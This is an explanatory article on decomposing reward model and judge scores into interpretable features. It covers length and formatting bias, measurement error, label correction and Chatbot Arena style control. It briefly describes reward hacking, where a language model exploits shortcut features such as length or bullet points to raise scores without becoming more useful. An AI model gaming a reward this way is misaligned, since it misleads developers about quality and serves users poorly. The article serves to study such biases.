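# Regression decomposition of reward scores onto interpretable response features

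## What a regression asks of a reward model

Regression decomposition of reward scores is a statistical method for finding which properties of a text go with high scores from an automatic grader. An analyst takes many responses written by language models and measures properties of each, such as its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), whether it contains a list, and how often it hedges. The analyst then collects the grader's score for each response and fits an equation that predicts the score from these properties, which gives a number for each property. These numbers take seconds to compute on a laptop, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting them.

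### Reward models and judges

Two kinds of grader are in common use. A reward model is a model that developers have trained to give a response a number, which stands for how good people would find the response. The training data consist of comparisons: people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, describe a reward model as essentially a language model with a linear head, a final layer that outputs a single number where an ordinary language model would predict the next token. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one, usually by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

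P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point, and a score of 3 for an answer about tax law need not mean the same as a score of 3 for a poem.

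The other kind of grader is a judge, a language model that follows plain-language instructions in its prompt to grade a response or choose between two. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) prompted a small open model to estimate, from 1 to 10, how a user with certain wishes would rate a chatbot's latest reply. The number a grader gives one response is a score, and its choice between two responses is a verdict. Regressions can work on either, and several studies apply the same method to people's ratings and votes.

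*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses of reward model scores. In post-training, developers adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several answers to one prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In evaluation, researchers use the scores to compare language models.

An unknown influence on the score does the most harm during training, because training favours whatever raises the score. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes the reward model as a proxy for a human preference that is inconsistent and often inaccessible. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies human approval in the training data without causing it, the language model can raise its scores without becoming more useful, which is called reward hacking.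 The paper connects reward hacking with familiar complaints that chatbots are wordy, agree with the user too readily and format everything. A developer who knew beforehand that the score rises with length or bullet points could do something about it, but the score is a single number that doesn't show which features raised it.

Regression is one of several ways to find out what determines a reward score. Verhoeven and colleagues also mention sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's internal representation of a text into separate components) and automated searches. An advantage of regression is that the analyst needs only the texts and their scores, not access to the reward model's internals.

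### Coefficients and shares of variance

Suppose an analyst plots the scores of a thousand responses against their lengths and draws the straight line that fits best:

score = a + b × length + error

Ordinary least squares, the standard method, defines the "best" line as the one that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The slope b is the coefficient of length, which is how much higher the score is, on average, for a response that is one unit longer. With several features in the equation, each has its own coefficient, which is the difference in score that goes with one more unit of that feature when the other features in the equation are held fixed.

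Revel and colleagues fitted such an equation to an open reward model whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, using 19 features that a language model had marked as present or absent in each text. The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09, so a text with that label scored about two points higher than one without it, given the same prompt and the same other 18 labels. The coefficient was −0.85 for an earlier version of the reward model that had not yet been trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data.

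The size of a coefficient depends on the units. The coefficient for length is a hundred times larger when length is measured in hundreds of tokens instead of single tokens, even though the reward model is the same. Analysts therefore often standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised coefficient gives the difference in score, in standard deviations of the score, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in the feature. Eshuijs and colleagues standardised because their judge's scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 when users asked for advice and 2.73 when they talked politics, so a difference of one raw point was relatively larger in the advice setting. Some studies standardise only the features and leave the score in raw points, so anyone comparing two coefficients needs to check the units first.

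The other main product of a regression is R², the share of variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and R² compares what the equation leaves over with what there was to begin with:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the scores)

R² is 1 when the equation predicts every score exactly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the mean each time. With a single feature, R² is the square of the correlation between the feature and the score, and if both are standardised, the slope equals that correlation.

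### Three questions about one feature

An analyst studying response length may want to know whether length correlates with the score, whether changing the length would change the score, or how much of the variation in scores length accounts for. The answers can differ widely for the same feature and reward model.

A correlation shows whether longer responses tend to score higher, which is enough for some purposes. Someone who only wants to guess which of two ordinary responses will score higher can use length without knowing why it predicts the score. This works as long as new responses resemble those used to measure the correlation.

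Even if longer responses score higher on average, making a given response longer may not raise its score. Reber and colleagues illustrate this problem with sentiment. Suppose that the negative texts in a collection also have more typos and sloppier formatting. Their average score will then be lower than that of the positive texts, even if sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores. Typos and formatting are confounders here, meaning that they affect the score and are correlated with sentiment but are not a consequence of it. Reber and colleagues propose defining a feature's influence causally, as the average change in score from changing that feature and nothing else about the response.

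A mediator also links the feature to the score, but it lies on the path between them. Suppose a writer adds two hundred words to a short answer about fixing a bicycle, and the new words cover a step that was missing. The score rises because the answer is more complete. That gain counts as an effect of length if the analyst wants to know what happens when a language model starts writing longer answers of this kind, but not if the analyst wants to know whether the reward model rewards length itself. The analyst can't settle this with statistics alone and has to decide which question matters before choosing what to hold fixed.

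Adding features to the equation is meant to move from association to effect. If the equation includes formatting as well as sentiment, the sentiment coefficient no longer includes the contribution of formatting. But holding formatting "fixed" is an arithmetic adjustment made on existing responses, without editing any of them. The coefficient equals the effect of changing sentiment only if the equation has the right form and contains every relevant variable. The error caused by leaving one out is called omitted-variable bias. A more direct method is to rewrite responses so that one feature changes and then score both versions.

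The share of variance cannot be used to answer either of these questions, because it depends on how much the feature varies among the sampled responses. If every response has exactly 300 tokens, length accounts for none of the variance in score, however strongly the reward model would react to a response of 600. Eshuijs and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they regressed their judge's score on a measure of how far each reply indulged the user, by encouraging a harmful plan or by taking the user's side in politics. This measure alone had an R² of 0.65 in the political conversations and 0.05 in conversations with a life-coach chatbot. Eshuijs and colleagues warn against concluding from the lower figure that the judge hardly rewarded harmful encouragement from the life coach, since the chatbots may simply have written safer replies there. They add that their coefficients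 describe what the judge rewarded among the responses their models generated, and that a different set of responses could give different ones.

### From one correlation to many features

The practice began with length. Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that language models write longer answers after training on a reward model, and had mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward models themselves. They generated eight responses to each prompt, correlated length with score within each set, and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.72 for a reward model trained on human preferences between answers to general questions, 0.55 for one trained on votes in technical forums, and 0.67 for one trained on synthetic dialogues. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on response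 length. On the general questions, the language model trained this way beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. Simulated annotators judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues concede that such annotators may also favour long answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) still reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between length and the output of a more recent reward model on preference pairs.

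A single correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effects of features that accompany it. Singhal and colleagues noted that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers may be more informative. Later studies therefore put several features into one regression. Revel and colleagues did this for reward models with their 19 labels, and Eshuijs and colleagues did it for a judge with their measure of indulgence plus nine counts and scores taken from the text, such as refusals, questions to the user and length.

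Studies of human votes have also come to control for more features. In 2024, Li and colleagues adapted an earlier correction for length, adding both length and formatting to the model that ranks chatbots on a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) extended the list to vocabulary, readability and sentence structure in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of a similar French website. They sharpen an older caution that length may reflect real completeness, so an analyst who controls for it may remove a sign of quality along with the bias.

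Regressing a reward model's scores on response features is a form of what psychologists call policy capturing. In the human version, a person judges many cases that differ in several respects, and a regression recovers the weight that each respect carried in the judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) regresses people's ratings of chatbot responses on twelve features and places this work in a line of psychological research that goes back to the 1950s. Length had the largest coefficient in those ratings, at 5.56 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation.

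### An invented example

With real reward models nobody knows the true equation, so it is hard to tell whether a regression has found it. An invented case avoids this. Suppose that some reward model scores responses as follows:

score = 0.2 × length + 0.3 × lists + 0.5 × completeness + noise

Lists stands for how much of the response is in list form, and completeness for how fully it answers the prompt. All the variables are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise is whatever else moves the score, and it is unrelated to the three features. Its variance is 0.358, the amount that brings the variance of the score to exactly 1. The features are correlated with each other, much as they might be in real text:

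| | Length | Lists | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lists | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The equation gives the effect of length alone. If one response is a standard deviation longer than another and equal to it in lists, completeness and noise, its score is 0.2 higher. A one-standard-deviation difference in completeness, with the other terms equal, changes the score by 0.5.

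Suppose an analyst has the scores but doesn't know the equation. The analyst can count tokens and list items with a few lines of code, but has no measure of completeness, because someone who knows what a full answer contains would have to read each response. The analyst starts with the simplest regression, score on length alone, and gets a slope of 0.63.

The slope of 0.63 is more than three times length's own effect. It is calculated correctly and would be the same with a billion responses. Longer responses do score higher by that amount on average, and length alone accounts for 40% of the variance in score. Yet a developer who padded every answer by one standard deviation, with words that added neither lists nor content, would gain only 0.2. Token counts and scores alone don't show where the other 0.43 comes from.

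## Measuring the features

To explain the rest of the slope, the analyst needs features besides length. Some are as easy to count as tokens. Others, such as hedging or eloquence, have no obvious unit, so the analyst searches for phrases that signal them or asks a language model whether a response has the property.

### Counts, word lists and labels

Formatting is easy to count because chatbots write it in Markdown, which marks up text with ordinary characters. A line that starts with a # sign is a header, a line that starts with a dash is a list item, and double asterisks around a phrase make it bold. Zilinskas and colleagues, in their French study of human votes, find each of these with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, do much the same for the pairs of answers on which they train a reward model, but their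 rules differ slightly. Zilinskas and colleagues accept headers with up to six # signs and count a line that starts with a plus sign as a list item. Wang and colleagues stop at four # signs and accept a round bullet character instead of the plus sign.

A count can be exact and still not measure the intended feature. A program that identifies list items by the marker at the start of a line will miss the list in "First, unplug the lamp. Second, remove the bulb" and will count a line of dialogue that opens with a dash as a list item.

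Word lists make it possible to count properties of the wording, such as caution. Eshuijs and colleagues, whose scores come from an AI judge, wrote their lists after reading the responses whose scores differed most from their measure of indulgence. Their caution list includes "it's crucial", "before making" and "may be". It also includes "lead to" and "such as", which appear in many sentences that don't hedge, and it omits "perhaps". Their refusal list includes "I cannot", so it would count "I cannot recommend this enough" as a refusal. Their rule for referrals to a professional is stricter and counts a sentence only if it contains both a verb such as "consult" and a noun such as "therapist".

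Helpfulness can't be measured with a word list. For their study of a reward model, Revel and colleagues took yes/no labels from GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Some of the definitions they gave it are specific. For example, the last reply is coherent if it has no logical errors and doesn't contradict what the chatbot said earlier. Others rely almost entirely on the labeller's judgment, such as counting a reply as helpful if it is "helpful to the human". Revel and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 3, but dropped them because GPT-4 Turbo applied the scale inconsistently. But yes/no labels are coarse. On 73% of the pairs, both responses got the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, although a person had preferred one of them.

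### Hedging and citations

Suppose one response has two hedges in 100 words and another has four hedges in 400 words. The longer response has twice as many hedges but half as many per word. If the analyst records only whether a response contains a hedge, both responses get the same value.

Each choice also builds in an assumption about the reward model. With a count, each extra "perhaps" changes the predicted score by the same amount. With a rate, it changes the predicted score four times as much in the 100-word response as in the 400-word one. With a yes/no feature, only the first hedge changes the predicted score.

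Eshuijs and colleagues measured caution and refusal as rates, and formatting as a yes/no feature. For questions to the user, they entered both the number of question marks and the rate of questions that open with a word such as "what" or "how" in the same regression. Only the rate had a clear association with the judge's score when users asked a general chatbot for advice, and only the number of question marks did when users talked to a life-coach chatbot. Because the two measures overlap, Eshuijs and colleagues suspect that the regression may have assigned the association to a different one in each setting, so neither result shows that only one kind of question affected the judge's score.

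The definition of a citation feature determines whether it measures the text alone or the text's relation to the world. A program can find a web address, or an author's name followed by a year. Checking whether the cited work exists and supports the sentence requires finding and reading it. Suppose an answer about aspirin cites three papers, one of which the chatbot made up. The citation count is three, and the share of correct citations is two thirds. A positive coefficient on the count would not show whether the reward model scores real and invented papers differently. To test that, the analyst would need to include a measure of correctness in the regression. The share is an awkward measure because it is undefined for answers without citations, and entering zero would group them with answers whose citations are all incorrect. Separate counts of correct and incorrect citations avoid this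 problem.

### Features that change with length

Many features rise with length simply because a longer response has more room for things like list items. Even a yes/no feature is more likely to be present in a longer response. If each stretch of 100 words independently has a 20% chance of containing a list, then 20% of 100-word responses contain at least one list and 67% of 500-word responses do.

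Wang and colleagues computed a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs, meant to make their reward model rely less on style when they retrained it. Pairs in which the preferred answer had more bullets than the rejected one tended to get slightly lower weights, with a correlation of −0.073. This correlation mostly reflected differences in length; among the 17,029 pairs whose answers differed by fewer than 30 words, it was 0.005.

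Dividing by length can cause the opposite problem, because a refusal rate then depends partly on how short the response is. "I cannot help with that" has five words and one refusal phrase, or 20 refusal phrases per 100 words. The same phrase in a 400-word response gives a rate of 0.25.

The type-token ratio, a common measure of vocabulary variety, has a similar defect. It is the number of unique words divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five unique words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. If the sentence continues "and the dog sat on the rug", the total rises to thirteen words but only eight are unique, so the ratio falls to 0.62 even though the writer's vocabulary hasn't become poorer. Any text has to reuse words like "the" and "on", so the ratio falls as texts grow.

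A moving window corrects the type-token ratio for text length. The analyst computes the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages the results. Every ratio comes from the same number of words, so long texts are not penalized. Zilinskas and colleagues included both versions in their regression of human votes. A response with an ordinary type-token ratio one standard deviation above its rival's had 26.3% lower odds of winning, which would suggest that people dislike a varied vocabulary. With the moving-window version, the odds were 16.8% higher. Zilinskas and colleagues attribute the negative association to the ordinary ratio's dependence on length, even though the regression also included length as a variable. The moving-window version had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with length.

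The moving window has limits too. It can't handle responses shorter than the window, which made up 4.9% of the French data. A text full of names and technical terms also scores as varied, whatever its style. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words, as a rough way of removing names, the figure fell from 16.8% to 13.3%.

### What noise does to the coefficients

A feature with a sensible definition may still come with errors. Suppose the analyst of the invented reward model adds lists to the regression, with completeness still missing. If both measures are perfect, the coefficient is 0.45 for length and 0.30 for lists. (Length partly stands in for completeness, which is why its coefficient isn't 0.2.)

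Suppose the measure of lists is noisy, for example because a small language model estimates how much of each response is in list form and its estimates are randomly too high or too low. The measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses. The true feature has a variance of 1, so with a reliability of 0.7 the measurements have a variance of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and noise accounts for 0.43 of it.

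If lists were the only feature in the equation, the slope would shrink to 70% of its proper value, from 0.57 to 0.40. With length in the equation it shrinks further. The correlation between length and lists is 0.6, so length predicts 0.6², or 36%, of the real variance in lists, and the coefficient of lists rests on the remaining 64%. Length predicts none of the noise. Once the regression holds length fixed, the real variance is down to 0.64 while the noise is still 0.43:

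coefficient of lists = 0.30 × 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.43) = 0.18

Some of the missing 0.12 is added to the coefficient of length. When length increases by one standard deviation, lists increase by 0.6 standard deviations on average, so length gains 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07, and its coefficient rises from 0.45 to 0.52, even though the reward model and the token counts haven't changed. The error is hard to detect from the fit, because R² only falls from 0.45 to 0.43. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because the same error affects each new batch. If the list measure were pure noise, the coefficient of length would be 0.63, the same as with no measure of lists.

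A program can measure length almost perfectly, but most of the features that accompany it are harder to measure. In studies of length bias, a regression can therefore make a reward model look more sensitive to length, and less sensitive to hedging or tone, than it is.

So far the errors have been random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes small, near-random errors, which mainly shrink coefficients and which standard methods can correct, from large errors that follow a pattern. Patterned errors can also make a coefficient too large, and the estimates may not approach the true values even if the analyst collects more texts. Suppose the labelling model makes no random errors, but adds 0.4 to its list rating for each standard deviation of completeness. The rating then carries information about completeness that the equation otherwise lacks. As a result,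 the coefficient of lists is 0.45 instead of 0.30, and that of length is 0.27 instead of 0.45.

### How far to trust a model's labels

Revel and colleagues checked their labels by having two smaller open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, repeat the labelling on a random 1% of the data. They report strong agreement with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, the labels from different models were sometimes uncorrelated.

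Eloquence had a coefficient of 0.81 in the final reward model, but that number depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and another labeller could well have produced a different one. The check against two small models can't show which model was wrong when they disagreed, and the small models may simply be worse at the task. Even if the models had agreed, the labels could still be wrong, since language models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

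Shared mistakes are a particular danger here because the labeller and the reward model are both language models. Suppose the labeller marks confident answers as helpful whether or not they help, and the reward model gives confident answers high scores. Helpfulness will then get a large coefficient even if the reward model can't recognise a helpful answer. Revel and colleagues call this circularity, and their data give some reason to worry about it. They compared the response that GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured in each pair with the one people chose. Leaving aside pairs where the labels favoured neither response, the labels matched the human choice 86% of the time when the reward model agreed with people both before and after its training on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, but only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them both times. The labeller and the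 reward model thus tended to disagree with people on the same pairs, though they were trained separately. A shared taste would explain this, but so would careless human choices on those pairs.

Eshuijs and colleagues measured indulgence with a different language model from the one that served as the judge, and checked its ratings against their own on 150 responses. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement with the average of two human raters was 0.79 for the model and 0.81 for the third human. But the model rated replies to people seeking advice as less harmful than the humans did, at 2.5 against 3.3 on a five-point scale. If that gap were the same for every response, it wouldn't affect the coefficient, because a regression uses only the differences between responses.

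### Correcting with human labels

Human labels on a sample of the responses can also correct the regression. Replacing the model's labels with the human ones in that sample isn't enough, because errors in the remaining labels may still bias the result (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025).

Nor is high accuracy a sufficient defence. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression with labels that were right 90% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, contained it in only 40%. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, requires experts to label a random sample of the documents. The researcher must know every document's chance of entering the sample, and no document may have a chance of zero. A statistical model then learns from the sample to predict the expert's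 label from the language model's label and other information, and each document in the sample gets a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection

Documents outside the sample keep the language model's predicted label. If experts label 100 documents out of 10,000, the chance of selection is 0.01, so each error they find is multiplied by 100 to account for the documents nobody checked. Individual corrected labels can look absurd. For example, a document with a prediction of 0.8 and an expert label of 0 gets a corrected label of −79.2. But the regression only needs the errors to balance out on average, and they do even if the language model's labels are badly biased.

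Egami and colleagues developed this for regressions in which the label is the outcome, the thing that the equation predicts. The linear regression in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) has the same arrangement: it estimates the effect of the labeller's errors on a human-labelled sample and subtracts it. In a regression of reward scores, the outcome is the score, which the analyst has exactly, and the doubtful labels are among the features. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with a method that needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst fits the equation to the large set of responses that have only model-made labels. The analyst then fits it twice to the small set that also has human labels, once with each kind of label, and uses the difference as an estimate of the bias:

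corrected coefficient = large set, model labels + (small set, human labels − small set, model labels)

Suppose the coefficient for lists is 0.18 in the large set. In the small set, it is 0.31 with human labels and 0.20 with model labels, a difference of 0.11. The corrected coefficient is 0.18 + 0.11 = 0.29. Both small-set coefficients are uncertain, but they come from the same responses, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference if the model's labels are fairly accurate.

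Kluger and colleagues tested this correction on house prices, using satellite images to predict night-time lighting and road density. Each trial had 40,000 data points, of which 1,500 had accurate measurements of every variable. The uncorrected regression consistently overstated the coefficient of lighting. A regression on the 1,500 alone was right on average, but varied so much that it was sometimes further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The corrected estimate was close to unbiased and varied less. Its confidence intervals hold for large samples however poor the labels are, but they only describe the coefficient that accurate labels would have given. In the invented example, the method would bring the coefficient of length back from 0.52 to 0.45, but not down to 0.2, because completeness is still missing from the equation.

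*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts. According to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), there is no formula for how best to divide effort between human and LLM labeling, and an analyst might sometimes do better to collect more human labels and use only those. These corrections also assume that the human labels are correct, an assumption that *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) examines. The assumption is reasonable for a feature such as whether a cited paper exists, but less so for eloquence, on which two careful readers may disagree about as often as two language models do.

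## Setting up the regression for scores and for verdicts

After measuring the features, the analyst chooses an equation relating them to the grader's output. Ordinary least squares works for scores, which can take any value. A verdict has only two possible values, so analysts use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win. In both cases the analyst should compare responses to the same prompt.

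### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Because the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, a reward model may score all poems above all answers about tax law. If tax answers are also longer than poems, a regression that pools all the responses will find that length goes with low scores. It will do so even if the longer response to each prompt scores higher, as in this invented case:

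| Prompt | Response | Length (hundreds of words) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | A | 4 | 1.0 |
| Tax question | B | 3 | 0.6 |
| Poem | A | 2 | 3.0 |
| Poem | B | 1 | 2.4 |

The longer response scores higher on both prompts, by 0.4 and 0.6. But the best-fit line through all four responses falls by 0.66 for every additional hundred words.

A prompt fixed effect corrects this by giving each prompt its own constant:

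score = α (one for each prompt) + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each prompt has its own constant α, which absorbs whatever raises or lowers all the scores for that prompt, such as its topic or difficulty. The coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on are the same for every prompt. Giving the tax question and the poem separate constants changes the slope from −0.66 to +0.5.

If each prompt has exactly two responses, the analyst can remove the constants by subtraction. Both responses have the same α, so it cancels:

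score of A − score of B = β₁ × (feature 1 of A − feature 1 of B) + … + error

Least squares gives the same coefficients for both equations. In the version with constants, the best α for a prompt leaves one response as far above its predicted score as the other is below, so each error is half the size of the error in the subtracted version. The squares of these two errors therefore add up to half the squared error in the subtracted version. This holds for every prompt and any choice of coefficients, so the same coefficients minimise both sums of squared errors.

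With a single feature, the solution is short:

β = sum of (feature difference × score difference) / sum of (feature difference)²

For the tax question and the poem, the slope is (1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Adding a third prompt with two 250-word recipes, which score 2.2 and 1.2, leaves the slope at 0.5, because their length difference is zero and adds nothing to the numerator or denominator. The same is true of any number of equal-length pairs. When the equation has several features, such pairs can still improve the length estimate indirectly by helping to determine the other coefficients. But they provide no direct evidence about length, so a huge dataset may contain very little evidence about a feature that rarely differs within a pair.

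The subtracted equation has no constant term. If the analyst always subtracts the rejected response from the preferred one and lets the software add a constant, the constant absorbs the average score lead of the preferred responses, and the coefficients can differ from those in the fixed-effects equation.

An analyst can also remove the constants by subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores and features, which works with any number of responses per prompt. Singhal and colleagues use the same logic when they compute correlations within each set of responses. But if the analyst runs an ordinary regression on pairs treated this way, the software counts two independent data points per pair when there is only one. The standard errors it reports, which measure how much a coefficient would vary from sample to sample, are then about 30% too small.

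Fixed effects remove only what responses to the same prompt have in common. If the longer of two recipes is also more complete, fixed effects don't remove that difference in completeness.

### One reward model before and after training

Revel and colleagues fitted the fixed-effects equation to 160,800 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. They scored each response with two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both models were trained on comparisons of answers to questions, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one was also trained on the Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 19 features of the responses. They treat two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, as the values the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 as features a reward model might learn by accident.

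They report coefficients for 15 features, after applying a rule that removes features which overlap too much with the others. These are some of them, in raw points of score:

| Feature of the last reply | Before | After | Standard error (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 0.014 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 0.009 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.007 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 | 0.015 |
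| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 0.011 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.030 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 | 0.040 |

The coefficients for harmlessness and privacy violation both changed sign after training on the preference data. The earlier reward model gave higher scores to replies that violated someone's privacy, and the later one gave them lower scores. The coefficient for eloquence, the largest in the earlier model, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

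Comparing raw points across two reward models is fair only if their scales are similar. The earlier model's scores ran from −6.9 to 7.1 and the later model's from −8.5 to 6.2, so the ranges are 14.0 and 14.7 points wide. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 10% of the range to about 5.5%, and a change of scale can't explain that drop. But a range depends only on the two most extreme texts, so standard deviations would make a sounder comparison.

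The before-and-after design runs both regressions on the same texts and labels, so subtracting one coefficient from the other gives exactly what the analyst would get by regressing each text's change in score on the features. For harmlessness, the difference is 2.94 points. An advantage over a regression on one reward model is that the subtraction cancels any penalty both models apply equally. If harmful replies in this dataset also tend to be badly written, for example, the penalty for bad writing cancels unless training changed it.

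Coherent replies can still score higher on average even though the coefficient for coherence is −0.38. The coefficient compares a coherent reply with an incoherent one that has the same labels for every other feature, including helpfulness and eloquence, and there may be few incoherent replies that are both helpful and eloquent.

Each coefficient's standard error depends on how often the two replies in a pair differ on that label. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 94.2% of the preferred replies and 89.5% of the rejected ones as harmless, so at most 16.3% of pairs, or about 26,000 of the 160,800, contain one harmless and one harmful reply. That maximum assumes no pair contains two harmful replies. Sexually explicit replies are much rarer, at 0.3% of the preferred and 0.7% of the rejected, so at most about 1,600 pairs differ on that label. The standard error of its coefficient is nearly six times that of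 eloquence, a label that roughly 30% of the replies received.

Another coefficient shows how fixed effects can expose a problem with the labels. In Revel and colleagues' later model, the quality of the user's vocabulary had a coefficient of 0.21. But they define a pair as two replies to the same prompt, so the user's words, and therefore this feature, should be identical in both texts. The coefficient must come from pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated the same words differently, perhaps because the chatbot's reply affected its rating. The standard error of 0.023 doesn't reflect this inconsistency because it covers only sampling error.

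These results are a poor guide to current reward models. Both models have 435 million parameters, which is small by present standards, and are built on a language model from 2021. The later reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred in 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier one. It had also trained on these pairs, so its coefficients might be different on new texts.

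### From scores to verdicts

When people or an AI judge choose between two responses, the analyst has no scores to subtract. The equation predicts the probability of a verdict instead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁ × (feature 1 of A − feature 1 of B) + β₂ × (feature 2 of A − feature 2 of B) + …)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in score written out as a sum of feature differences. It needs no prompt constants, because both responses answer the same prompt and any constant would cancel. The analyst finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable.

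The coefficients are easiest to interpret in terms of odds. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The sum inside σ is the natural logarithm of the odds. One more unit of a feature with coefficient β adds β to that logarithm, which multiplies the odds by e^β, where e is about 2.718.

For example, in April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues reported in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* a coefficient of 0.2381 for answer length in a regression of human votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the chatbot-ranking website. Since e^0.2381 is 1.27, a lead of one standardised unit in length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.27. A response with a 50% chance of winning would go to 56%, and one with an 80% chance would go to 83.5%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor changes the probability most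 near 50% and less towards 0% or 100%.

Scores from a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula are already in log-odds units, because training fits the difference between two scores to the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 2.09 points for harmlessness would correspond to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the harmless reply, other things equal. These are the reward model's predicted odds, and people may choose differently.

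An analyst who has scores shouldn't turn them into verdicts before fitting the regression, because doing so discards the size of each lead. A lead of 0.1 points and a lead of 4 points would both become a win.

Verdict equations often contain extra terms for how the comparison was set up. A constant inside σ measures the advantage of being shown on one side. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), unrelated to Revel and colleagues' SEAL, describes a ranking based on votes that users cast mid-conversation. Its equation includes a constant and an indicator for the chatbot the user was already talking to. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each chatbot.

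Arena added similar terms to its equation in May 2026, after it began turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes in these comparisons favoured the chatbot on the left and chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena gave each bias its own feature so that neither would inflate a chatbot's ranking.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

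Arena's main purpose is to rank chatbots. Its basic equation has no text features at all, only a strength for each chatbot:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

This is also a logistic regression. The features record which chatbots took part, with 1 for the chatbot on one side, −1 for its opponent and 0 for all the others. Arena multiplies the resulting strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which makes them look like chess ratings without changing the predictions.

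LMSYS, the research group behind the site, wanted to separate the appeal of a chatbot's style from the quality of its content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the equation: answer length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. The regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the style coefficients together. A chatbot's strength then describes how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

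The equation doesn't use the raw difference in tokens. LMSYS divides it by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is about 0.02 in size for responses of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. A response twice as long as its rival always gets 0.33, and no response can get more than 1. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, which treats the two cases as equal. Both choices assume something about how readers respond to length.

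LMSYS then standardises the result, and Chen and colleagues extend the same method, so their 1.27 is for a difference of one standard deviation in this ratio. They don't report the size of that standard deviation, so nobody can convert the coefficient into tokens. If it were 0.3, a response twice as long as its rival would be 1.1 standard deviations ahead, and its odds of winning would be 1.3 times as high.

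The style coefficients depend on which features are in the equation:

| Features in the equation | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

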